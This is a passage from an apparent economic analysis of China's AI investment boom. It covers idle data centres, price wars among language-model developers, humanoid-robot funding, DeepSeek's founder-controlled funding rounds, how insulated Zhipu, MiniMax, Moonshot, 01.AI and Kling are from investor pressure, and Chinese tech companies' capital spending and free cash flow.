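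Location matters too. The west has about a third of China's AI computing power but only 11% of the demand, by market estimates that Guo Jin cites. Signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for applications such as self-driving cars. But a western site can do well if it suits its customers. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap electricity and is close to Beijing, has attracted several of the largest technology companies.

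Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 facilities and also found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this partly to the industry's history of building for many small customers, whereas AI needs large sites for a few very large ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, now occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. A half-empty building designed for hundreds of small tenants is of little use to a customer that size.

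Better management could recover some of the idle capacity. Economic Daily describes a project that struggled because its staff didn't know the underlying software. After the supplier's engineers came in to tune the system, use rose above 80%.

### The war of a hundred models

The state played less of a role in the rush to build language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, China's internet companies and dozens of start-ups hurried to release competing models. Wang counts at least 130 Chinese models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total, many of them nearly identical. Chinese commentators call this competition the Hundred Model War. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called it "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power", though Baidu was competing too and stood to gain from fewer rivals.

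Saige Dadao says the government took the more active role in data centres and domestic chips, while companies led in language models. The waste in the Hundred Model War is therefore weak evidence about how wasteful state money is. Private investors also crowd into fashionable sectors, and a foreign product launch set off this rush.

Wang writes that the price war cut the price of API access to models by more than 90%. Usage on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Cheap models helped spread the technology, the main benefit that defenders of overbuilding claim.

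But competition alone can't have produced a lasting cut of that size. Suppose a company charges 12 yuan for a million tokens that cost it 10 yuan to supply. A price war can eliminate its 2 yuan margin, but the company can keep charging 1.20 yuan only if its costs also fall or someone keeps covering its losses. Developers everywhere were learning to run models with less computing, and prices fell steeply outside China as well. Competition probably made Chinese companies pass on the savings sooner, but that would not have required 130 models, since even ten serious competitors can have a price war.

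Many of the model companies founded in the rush are now selling shares at lower valuations, changing their business or closing. Society loses less than their investors do, because the engineers take their skills elsewhere and the chips can train other companies' models. But the country can't recover the engineering and computing time spent on near-identical models.

### Humanoid robots

Robotics better fits the pattern of local governments and companies following a central signal. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon issued their own plans and set up funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market, according to Wang. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups in "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, raised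 about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds, or about 82 million yuan a round. This category is broader than humanoid robots, so not all of the rounds went to the 150 manufacturers.

Investors also crowded into individual companies. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, had operated since 2016 without attracting much notice. After the 2023 guidelines, it quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-backed internet fund and private investors including Meituan. State funds from Beijing and Shanghai invested later, along with Tencent and Alibaba. After Unitree's robots danced on the national New Year television gala in 2025, private share sales reportedly valued the company at more than 15 billion yuan. It has since applied to list at a valuation of 42 billion yuan.

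Unitree's early investors have done very well on paper, but its share price is a poor guide to how many robots customers will buy. The money invested in the other 150 or so companies can't be called wasted yet, since most of them are only a few years old. Most will probably fail, as new manufacturers in a crowded market usually do. Nobody yet knows how much they will have spent by then, or whether competing with so many rivals will have helped the survivors.

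### Beijing's warnings

The central government has tried to stop the duplication. Early in 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. According to Reuters, it also aimed to require new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing power and meet a minimum rate of use.

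Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive local investment in AI in July 2025. The following month, according to Fortune, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach. But Zhang was expanding on the government's AI Plus plan, published that week, which set a target of 70% penetration. A mayor who heard both messages could reasonably decide that having no AI projects was riskier than having too many.

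China seems to have met one of its official goals for data centres. Sixth Tone reported that the NDRC wanted at least 60% of data-centre capacity online by the end of 2025, and the ministry's figure for filled racks was 71.4% the following June. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and rising demand for AI would have filled some racks without any policy.

Building has continued. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (新华网, 2026). That growth doesn't prove that local governments ignored the warnings, because the total includes clusters that internet companies built for their own use. The new projects are better evidence. Saige Dadao reports that nearly 400 AI computing centres were planned or under construction in June 2026, in addition to more than 500 already in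 use. In July, the city of Qingyang in Gansu province started work on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre with room for 100,000 chips.

Officials have had even less success with price wars. Xi called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo launched a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for ever fiercer competition for shrinking returns. Companies signed pledges, regulators drafted a ban on selling below cost, and the state arranged a few mergers. Wang finds no meaningful results so far. He reports that many observers doubt the state will act forcefully, because low prices hurt companies but help the state spread AI through the economy.

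Losses may have restrained local governments more than speeches did. By the month Xi urged caution, Reuters had already counted more than 100 cancelled projects, which it took as a sign that local governments were worried about their returns.

### What does the waste add up to?

There is no reliable total for the capital China has wasted on AI, and the available figures give very different answers. State spending on computing centres in the Reuters review totals 39.5 billion yuan from 2023 to mid-2025. If 70% of that was wasted, the loss was about 28 billion. Keji Sishao puts planned investment in 128 AI computing projects at more than 430 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025 alone, and 70% of that would be about 300 billion. The smaller total leaves out private and much other spending, while the larger one includes plans that companies may never carry out. Both calculations are also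 unsound because they treat idle capacity as waste, and a centre that is 70% idle this year may be full in two years.

A 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, *Industrial Policy in China*, estimates that support for favoured sectors costs about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates that this support lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2%, because it draws labour and capital away from companies that would use them better. These figures cover subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land across all the sectors the government supports. They suggest that misdirected investment seriously harms China's economy, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from AI.

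Cities and listed companies have borne some of the losses. Saige Dadao writes that many local computing centres belong to city-owned financing companies that already have heavy debts, so a failed centre makes a city's finances worse. Sinnet, a listed data-centre operator, added a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and lost about 759 million yuan on revenue of 7.18 billion yuan. It had filled only around 60% of its racks.

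### Is AI like electric cars?

Wang argues that Chinese industrial policy both wastes capital and creates world-leading industries, and the main example is electric cars. Some 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, drawn by subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to production licences. Around 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink and competition grew in 2020. Years of price wars forced the survivors to cut costs, which helped them abroad. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, 38% more than Tesla.

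But BYD had been making cars since the early 2000s, before that rush began, just as Unitree had been making robots for years before the ministry's guidelines. BYD's success doesn't by itself show that the failed ventures were worth paying for. That depends on whether they helped BYD indirectly, by giving battery makers more orders, training engineers or forcing BYD to cut its costs. This is plausible, but a few dozen ventures might have helped as much as 500. The shake-out isn't over, and analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

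The electric car precedent is also a poor argument for protecting companies from pressure for profit, because most of the 400 closures came after the state began to withdraw its support. If electric cars are a success for industrial policy, the lesson is to help many companies start and then let most of them fail, which is consistent with the theory of soft budget constraints. A city that keeps an empty data centre going for the sake of its statistics is not letting failed projects close.

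Robots resemble cars most closely. They are physical products that cost less to make as factories produce more, and suppliers of motors or batteries can serve whichever robot maker survives. A glut at home would also push companies to seek buyers abroad, as it did Chinese carmakers. WeRide, a self-driving company in Guangzhou, already runs more than 100 robotaxis in the Middle East.

The comparison holds for language models' prices and exports, but not for the assets that failed companies leave behind. Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In March they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But a language model may be out of date within months, while a car design can sell for years. A buyer can use a bankrupt car maker's factory to build other cars,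 but would get almost nothing of value from a bankrupt developer's 2023 model unless the engineers came too.

The argument is weakest for data centres, because spare capacity doesn't lower prices if customers can't use it. Surplus electric cars compete for largely the same buyers, so a glut lowers prices across the market. But idle chips of a little-known brand in Gansu don't compete with H100s in Beijing if a customer's software won't run on them. In 2026 rents for H100 servers rose by almost half in five months while local centres elsewhere stood empty, so overbuilding had not delivered the cheap computing that was supposed to justify it.

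Idle time also costs more when equipment ages quickly. Suppose a server could be rented out for five years but has no customers for the first two. If the market rent stays constant, the owner loses 40% of the server's potential lifetime income. If the rent falls by 30% a year as better chips appear, the owner loses 61%, because the first two years were the most valuable. Keji Sishao warns that chips now improve so fast that AI equipment may be useful for less than two years, in which case the owner would earn no rent at all.

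Scarcity can reverse this for the best chips. Guo Jin reports that buyers now value some high-end chips at 70% of their original price after five years of use, so an owner who bought the right ones too early may still make a profit. Buildings and power connections last even longer and can serve newer equipment. Owners of lesser-known chips can't count on scarcity to help them, because customers hesitate to place an order even during a shortage. Moving an AI model to these chips takes expensive rewriting and testing, with few software tools to help.

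## Are China's leading model developers insulated from their investors?

Language models can go out of date within months, so the companies that train them must raise money often, which gives investors many chances to ask about profits. China's leading model developers have faced little pressure to make a profit soon, mostly because their founders have control or investors are competing to buy shares. State investors put large sums into DeepSeek only after its founder had made sure that no investor could tell him what to do.

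The developers differ in how far their investors can still vote against the managers, sell their shares, withhold money for the next round or demand repayment.

### DeepSeek's founder sets the terms

DeepSeek took no outside venture money until June 2026. Before then, High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from its own balance sheet (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). DeepSeek had no venture fund waiting for an exit, nor a state fund protecting it from that pressure.

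DeepSeek's need to keep its staff may have done more than any investor to end this arrangement. Huxiu's *DeepSeek的悖论* (虎嗅, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that one of the main reasons for raising money was to put a clearer value on employees' share options, to stop rivals from poaching staff. Without a valuation, it is hard for employees to compare their options with a rival's offer. A main author of DeepSeek's R1 paper had left for ByteDance, and a training team veteran had gone to Tencent.

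DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund supplied about 1 billion, or 2% of the total. Earlier speculation had the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, leading the round.

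DeepSeek's funding came with unusual terms. The technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that every outside investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity Liang controls, give up its votes, and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Huxiu also reports that the AI fund was exempt from the lock-up, and adds that the other outside investors got no board seats.

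DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of this, and the press accounts don't fully agree. Their figures for the company's value after the June round range from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan. Huxiu reports both that Liang holds 100% of the votes and that the AI fund kept its votes, which can't both be literally true. But the reports agree that ordinary investors have no say and that Liang is in charge.

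The AI fund's votes don't change that, because its one billion yuan bought between 0.25% and 0.3% of the company, depending on the valuation. A government shareholder may have influence beyond its votes, but a Chinese company has good reason to listen to the government whether or not the government owns shares.

### More state money on the same terms

DeepSeek started raising money again within weeks. According to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), it first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and then about 100 billion. State investors took a much larger part this time:

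| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | 330–400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (10 billion each), China Mobile and Citic Securities (about 8 billion each) |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
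| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
| Votes for ordinary investors | None | None |

Company registration records from November show how Liang kept control. The new investors are limited partners in a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to Guo Wenqing (郭文青, 2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The general partner, which makes the decisions, is a company 99% owned by Liang, although it holds only 0.0001% of the partnership. This reverses the usual roles, because venture firms such as IDG Capital are passive investors and the founder manages their stake.

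*DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) estimates that Liang still owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. He could therefore have won any ordinary vote even if every investor had kept its votes. The investors gave up more by accepting limits on when they could sell than by giving up their votes.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang Xiaoxiao 杨小小, 2026) lists each partner's share, so the 27% can be checked. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion. On that basis, China Mobile and Citic Securities each put in 8 billion, a fund linked to the insurer China Life 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion, two vehicles linked to CICC 2 billion, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.7 billion. With the national AI fund's 1 billion, these add up to about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round.

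The AI fund seems to have bought shares in DeepSeek directly, since it isn't among the 31 new partners. The new shares make up 17.43% of the enlarged company, 0.16 percentage points more than the partnership holds. At the reported valuation, that difference is worth about 1 billion yuan, the amount the fund reportedly invested. Its two investments would together give it roughly 0.4% of DeepSeek.

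Most of the state's 28.7 billion yuan therefore came from telecoms operators and financial companies, which may want a profit or a business partner as much as private investors do. Citic Securities has a further interest because DeepSeek has hired it to prepare a stock listing. The 27% excludes any state money inside the private funds. The venture firm Monolith invested about 7.5 billion yuan through a fund whose backers include 13 listed companies, among them the drinks chain Mixue and the miner Zijin.

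Some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers. The answer was almost always that there was no room to negotiate, a person involved in the deal told Yang. DeepSeek vetted the funds' own backers, rejected at least one that several fund managers wanted, and gave investors little information about itself. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

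The order of events is the best evidence that founder control, rather than state money, insulated DeepSeek from investors. Before the state held any shares, DeepSeek had no outside investors. In June, when the state supplied 2% of the money, the company set terms that gave investors no vote, and it kept those terms in October, when the state supplied 27%. The one state investor whose rules conflicted with the terms had to stay out.

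State priority may still have helped DeepSeek indirectly. Yang reports that many investors said they took part partly to support Chinese models. Companies that want to please Beijing might accept worse terms from DeepSeek than from a games company. But investors also had commercial motives. Industrial investors hope to use DeepSeek's technology, and some of the internet platforms plan to do business with it. Investors who cared mainly about financial returns examined the price more closely, and some decided to wait after accounting for taxes and other costs.

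### Has DeepSeek changed course to earn money?

According to Jiang, Liang told investors before the June round that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Since then the company has raised its prices steeply, hired a finance chief and started preparing for a listing.

In August DeepSeek raised the price of API access, which lets other companies' software use its models, to between 2.3 and 4.5 times the previous level. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek's $74 Billion Mega-Raise Resumes Amid Price Hike Warning* (2026) describes this as its second increase in a row. By late September its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Annualised revenue estimates a year's sales from the recent pace, so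 one unusually good month can inflate it. A billion dollars a year is about 560 million yuan a month, more than the 475 million yuan that DeepSeek reportedly took in over the first seven months of 2026 combined.

Investor pressure is only one possible reason for the higher prices. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power to train new models, which leaves less than 30% to serve customers. A company with too few chips to serve all its customers would raise prices even without pressure to make a profit.

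DeepSeek didn't need the increase to cover the cost of serving those customers either. Its gross margin on API sales was 82.9% in the first seven months of the year, meaning it spent about 17 yuan on running the models for every 100 yuan customers paid. That margin excludes research, salaries and other costs, including the cost of training, which takes most of the chips.

Liang also told investors in September that raising revenue was not a priority. DeepSeek's chatbot app is still free and has no advertisements. A company under strong pressure for profit would probably sell some advertising or move chips from training to serving paying customers. DeepSeek has done neither, so it seems to be earning more from its customers without giving up much research.

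A DeepSeek listing could change more than the prices have. According to Liu Xiaojie's (刘晓洁) *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026), Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not the goal. In September a former partner at Hillhouse's venture arm became DeepSeek's chief financial officer. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company plans to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027 on Shanghai's board for technology companies.

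A listing in 2027 would end the June investors' lock-up several years early. They agreed to wait five years, but they may have expected a much shorter wait. Huxiu points out that the Shanghai board allows shares with unequal voting rights, so Liang could keep control after the listing. The new shareholders could then sell their shares but not replace him.

DeepSeek also has less reason than most companies to worry that investors won't fund its next round. It raised about 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds, including 20 billion from Liang himself. If it lost 20 billion yuan a year, the money would last almost eight years. But it may spend the money much faster, because the chips it wants are getting more expensive. Zhidongxi reports that the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of fundraising.

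DeepSeek doubled the size of the October round partly because of those prices and partly to prepare for a possible collapse of the AI bubble. The second reason is some evidence that it doesn't expect the state to rescue it, because a company with a soft budget constraint would have less reason to save before a crash.

Founder control also leaves one kind of profit discipline in place, because Liang owns about two thirds of DeepSeek and would bear that share of the loss if it wasted its money. The bad founders in Dewatripont and Maskin's model gain from continuing a failing project with someone else's money, and Liang has much less to gain from doing so. But no investor can stop him if he is wrong about which research will work.

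### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and MiniMax have no comparable protection, because investors who doubt them can sell their shares now that both companies are listed in Hong Kong, as they have been since January 2026. For most of the year, though, there were plenty of buyers, and high share prices let the companies raise money cheaply.

Zhipu's first half-year report as a listed company shows fast growth and large losses:

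| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |
| Gross margin on API sales | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| API sales as a share of revenue | 15.2% | 86.5% |

The net loss shrank, but the adjusted loss grew. The adjusted figure is the better guide to whether the business is getting closer to profit, because it leaves out items such as share awards to staff and changes in the book value of financial instruments. The business was not getting closer to profit because it spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, about 2.2 times its revenue.

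Zhipu has changed its business a great deal to earn this revenue. It used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' computers, but now charges mainly for use of its models over the internet, above all for writing software. Li Jia (李佳, 2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, reports that Zhipu's average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Zhipu also raised the price of its subscription for programmers. Over the same period, its cost per token fell by about 80%, and it cut sales and administrative spending.

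Revenue kept growing after June. Zhipu's managers put annualised revenue at $1.6 billion in August, based on multiplying that month's revenue by twelve. That implies monthly revenue of about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. If the API margin stayed at 24.6%, six months at August's pace would bring a gross profit of about 1.3 billion yuan, still less than the first half's research spending. Revenue would have to rise by another 60% to cover that spending, and research costs are rising too. Zhipu can therefore describe a path to profit, but it depends on several more months of very fast growth.

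Zhipu's share price has swung far more than its business has. AIX Caijing (AIX财经, 2026) reports in *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* that the price rose from 116.2 Hong Kong dollars at the listing to a peak of 2,980 on 22 June, when the company was worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars. By 31 August the price had fallen 60% to 1,195, still more than ten times the listing price.

In July, Zhipu used its high share price to raise about HK$31.4 billion (27 billion yuan) by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each. The new shares made up only about 4% of the company, but the proceeds would cover almost seven years of adjusted losses at the first half's rate. At the listing price, Zhipu would have had to sell more than a third of the company to raise the same amount.

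Shareholders who bought in July had lost a quarter of their money by the end of August, and they may be less willing to invest when Zhipu next raises money. A high share price therefore frees a company from investor pressure only while the price stays high, although Zhipu can keep the cash it has already raised.

Before it listed, Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in several cities, including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. This money helped it through years of little revenue, so state funding may have mattered more to Zhipu than to DeepSeek. But a few city funds can't support the share price of a company worth more than 500 billion Hong Kong dollars if other shareholders decide to sell. The sum Zhipu raised in July also depended on investors' enthusiasm, and city officials didn't set the price.

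MiniMax started from a smaller base. Its revenue rose 159% in 2025, to $79 million, and it made a loss, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). MiniMax says its annualised revenue then rose from $150 million in February 2026 to $800 million in August. It is also preparing to spend heavily on computing. At the end of August it raised the ceiling on its spending with Alibaba's cloud business to $1.2 billion, TechNode reported.

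Both companies' shares have fallen sharply from their highs, partly because investors who bought before the listings sold when their lock-ups ended. Many had made large gains, and a fund that needs to return cash to its own investors has reason to sell even if it thinks highly of the company. These sales don't take money from the company, but they lower the price it can get for new shares.

So far, investors have wanted revenue growth from Zhipu and MiniMax more than profit. Caixin reported in May that investors valued both companies at more than 100 times annualised revenue, compared with 20 to 30 times for the American developer Anthropic. Zhipu's ratio had fallen to about 44 by the end of August because its revenue had grown while its shares had fallen. Caixin suggests that investors may return to judging AI companies by their earnings once Anthropic goes public.

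In October, DeepSeek's investors paid about 90 times annualised revenue for non-voting shares, roughly twice Zhipu's ratio in August. Investors could instead have bought Zhipu shares, which carry votes and can be sold at any time. Those who chose DeepSeek must have expected it to grow faster, valued a business relationship with it, or wanted a stake for reasons other than profit.

### Moonshot and the next round

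Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has relied on private investors and has raised money quickly. Caixin reports that the company completed a funding round at an $8 billion valuation and immediately opened another at $17 billion, which it soon raised to $18 billion. By mid-June 2026 its valuation had reached $30 billion, according to Jiang.

Rising valuations weaken investors' main threat, which is to refuse to fund the next round. A company valued at $8 billion after a round must sell 12.5% of itself to raise $1 billion. At $30 billion, it sells only 3.3%. Existing shareholders also have less to complain about, because their stakes are worth more.

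But Moonshot doesn't have DeepSeek's control structure or Zhipu's stock listing. Each time it runs short of money, it has to find investors willing to buy its shares. It could therefore lose its freedom from investor pressure quickly, even if no investor enforces a contract or wins a vote.

Few developers have had this choice of investors. Huxiu counted just 22 funding rounds in 2025 among companies that build general-purpose models, and only MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot raised more than 1 billion yuan in a single round. More than a hundred Chinese models had appeared by 2023, but Caixin now counts five leading start-ups, these three plus DeepSeek and StepFun. Most companies that tried to build models found it harder to keep operating at a loss than the survivors' experience suggests.

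Even the leaders have less money to draw on than their American rivals. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites Boston Consulting Group's estimate that American AI start-ups received more than $380 billion in venture money between 2023 and 2026, while Chinese ones received barely a tenth of that. Yap has an interest in the conclusion, since he runs the Asian business of a financing company and argues for new sources of funding. DeepSeek's October round has since narrowed the gap a little.

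### What state investors asked of 01.AI and Kling

01.AI, founded by the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, shows what can happen to a developer that falls behind. It gave up training the largest models, and in September 2026 its public platform stopped offering trials and API access. It now adapts open models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, for business customers, and earns about half its revenue outside China.

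State investors came in after this retreat. In October, investors backed by Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). The company will set up its headquarters in Linping, along with a base for helping businesses adopt AI.

The deal fits the pattern of local governments caring more about where a company is located than how soon it makes a profit. It may well give 01.AI more time. But it funds a business that adapts existing models for customers, and state money didn't keep the company competing to train the best models. If China's state investors were determined to rescue any struggling model developer, 01.AI would have been an obvious candidate much earlier.

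Kling, which generates video, began inside Kuaishou, a listed short-video company that could pay for Kling's models out of its other earnings. Kuaishou then separated Kling and brought in outside investors. The national AI fund agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the company, and CP Robot, part of the Thai group Charoen Pokphand, agreed to invest about 131 million yuan for 0.11%. These prices value Kling at around 120 billion yuan, or about $18 billion.

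Both investors also got redemption rights, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The state's AI fund can therefore ask for its money back under agreed conditions, just as a commercial investor can. It could have set an example of patience by forgoing this right, since its purpose is to develop Chinese AI and its stake is too small to matter much to Kling's survival.

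At DeepSeek, the same fund also kept its voting rights and avoided the lock-up, while private investors accepted worse terms. Two companies are a small sample, and the fund may be less demanding with little-known start-ups. But in both deals it protected itself at least as well as the private investors did.

Kling's separation from Kuaishou has probably exposed it to more investor pressure. When it was a division, only Kuaishou's managers and shareholders could complain about its losses. Now it also has its own investors, who will expect a listing or some other way to get their money out. Kuaishou also has a financial motive for the separation, because valuing Kling separately lets investors see how much of Kuaishou's market value, which Caixin puts at about $29.7 billion, comes from AI.

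### Founder, parent, market or state?

The six companies owe their freedom to different things, and each could lose it in a different way:

| Company | Main source of insulation | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder control, and until June 2026 the founder's hedge fund | Spending its cash faster than expected, or losing staff to rivals |
| Zhipu | Eager stock-market investors, with some earlier help from city funds | A fall in its share price before the next share sale |
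| MiniMax | Eager stock-market investors | A fall in its share price before the next share sale |
| Moonshot | Eager private investors | A funding round that nobody wants to join |
| Kling | A rich parent | Losses that Kuaishou's shareholders won't accept, or redemption demands |
| 01.AI | Local state investors, since October 2026 | A change in what Hangzhou and Linping want |

The categories overlap. DeepSeek's founder could dictate terms partly because investors were so eager, and a founder with a weaker company would have had to give them voting rights. Zhipu might not have survived until its stock market listing without its early state investors. Still, 01.AI is the only one of the six that now seems to be insulated mainly by the state, and it no longer competes to train the largest models.

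State investors also put far more money into the company that needed it least. They supplied about 28.7 billion yuan of DeepSeek's October round, when it was turning investors away, and only hundreds of millions of yuan for 01.AI in the same month. They behaved much more like private investors, who also wanted to own part of the winner, than like a state trying to rescue its weakest developers.

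## Would China's AI spending survive a fall in the stock market?

The steep fall in Chinese technology shares in the second half of 2026 provides some evidence. The STAR 50, an index of leading companies on Shanghai's technology board, lost 40% in less than four months, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by The Straits Times in late October. About $480 billion of market value disappeared. The Nasdaq had dropped only 6% from its record high at that point.

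The fall weakened the main protection for most of China's model developers, which was investors' eagerness to buy their shares. But these developers buy only a small share of the chips and data centres. Larger companies buy most of them, so the size of the boom depends mainly on how long those companies can keep paying.

### Who pays for the chips?

The research firm Rhodium Group surveyed 13 companies for *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026:

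- the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three state telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

Rhodium calls all 13 listed, but Huawei belongs to its employees and has no shares on any exchange.

Rhodium Group expects capital expenditure on AI infrastructure to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and another 39% in 2027. That implies about 459 billion yuan in 2025, close to the 490 billion that Zhang Yu's team had forecast for the technology and telecoms companies. Rhodium's total seems to include ByteDance, which isn't among the 13, because Rhodium names ByteDance's spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth.

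State funds are small by comparison. The National AI Industry Investment Fund's entire 60 billion yuan equals about 6% of that one year's capital expenditure. If the fund invests its money over five years, it will supply 12 billion yuan a year, or a little over 1%. Even the third phase of the Big Fund for chips, at 344 billion yuan, equals only 37% of that year's spending, and it also has to last for years.

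This comparison leaves out the three state telecoms operators, whose investment is part of Rhodium's total of 932 billion yuan. But private companies probably account for more than half of that total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent spent another 132 billion in the third quarter. ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion over the year. These figures add up to 540 billion yuan, or 58% of Rhodium's total. They include some spending on things other than AI, but leave out Baidu's spending in the third quarter and all three listed companies' spending in the fourth.

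The state could do much more. Bamboo Works mentions a reported plan to invest around 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of AI data centres. That would average about 400 billion yuan a year, or 43% of the 2026 total. Officials were still working out the details in August.

### Spending more than they earn

A company with positive free cash flow can pay for its own investment. Once free cash flow turns negative, the company has to use its savings, sell assets, borrow or issue shares, and most of these require someone else's agreement.

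Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the deterioration came after March. Huxiu's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), an article on how technology companies finance AI, gives second-quarter outflows of 44.7 billion yuan at Alibaba, 13.8 billion at Tencent and 8 billion at Baidu. Together with the half-year total, these figures imply that the three companies had positive free cash flow of about 50 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, Alibaba and Tencent alone had outflows of 104 billion combined.

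A very profitable company can still spend far more cash than it brings in, as Tencent did in the third quarter. It earned 63.6 billion yuan, according to Phoenix's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (凤凰网, 2026). But its operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash because it had paid in advance for a lot of computing power. It then spent 65.1 billion on capital expenditure and 6.6 billion on media content and leases, which left free cash flow at minus 69.1 billion.

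Tencent says the figure would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan without the advance payments, so the payments came to about 86 billion. The payments are for computing that Tencent will use later, and the strain would ease if it stopped ordering more. However, it had already prepaid about 51 billion yuan in the second quarter, and it has set no limit on its spending.

In August, days after reporting that its quarterly profit had fallen by about three quarters, Alibaba offered 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each to raise HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion). It already had plenty of money, with 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June. According to Huxiu, Alibaba sold shares to match its funding to its assets, since a data centre takes years to pay for itself and a company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares.

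Investors were willing to fund Alibaba and ordered more shares than it had first planned to sell. They had more influence over the share price than over whether the company could raise money. If the price had been 40% lower, Alibaba would have had to issue about 1.18 billion shares to raise the same amount, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller stake. A board that wants to avoid this has a reason to spend less, even if no shareholder votes against its plans.

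Chinese technology companies also borrow, mostly from banks. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), which summarises Rhodium's report and adds some material, explains that bank loans require less disclosure than bonds and that banks like data centres as collateral. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on long-term bonds.

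Interest rates are low throughout China's economy, which probably explains much of why AI companies can borrow cheaply, so their cheap loans are not necessarily a sign of state support for AI. ByteDance, which has no listed shares to sell, reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion outside mainland China from about 30 banks in September.

### Is American money stricter?

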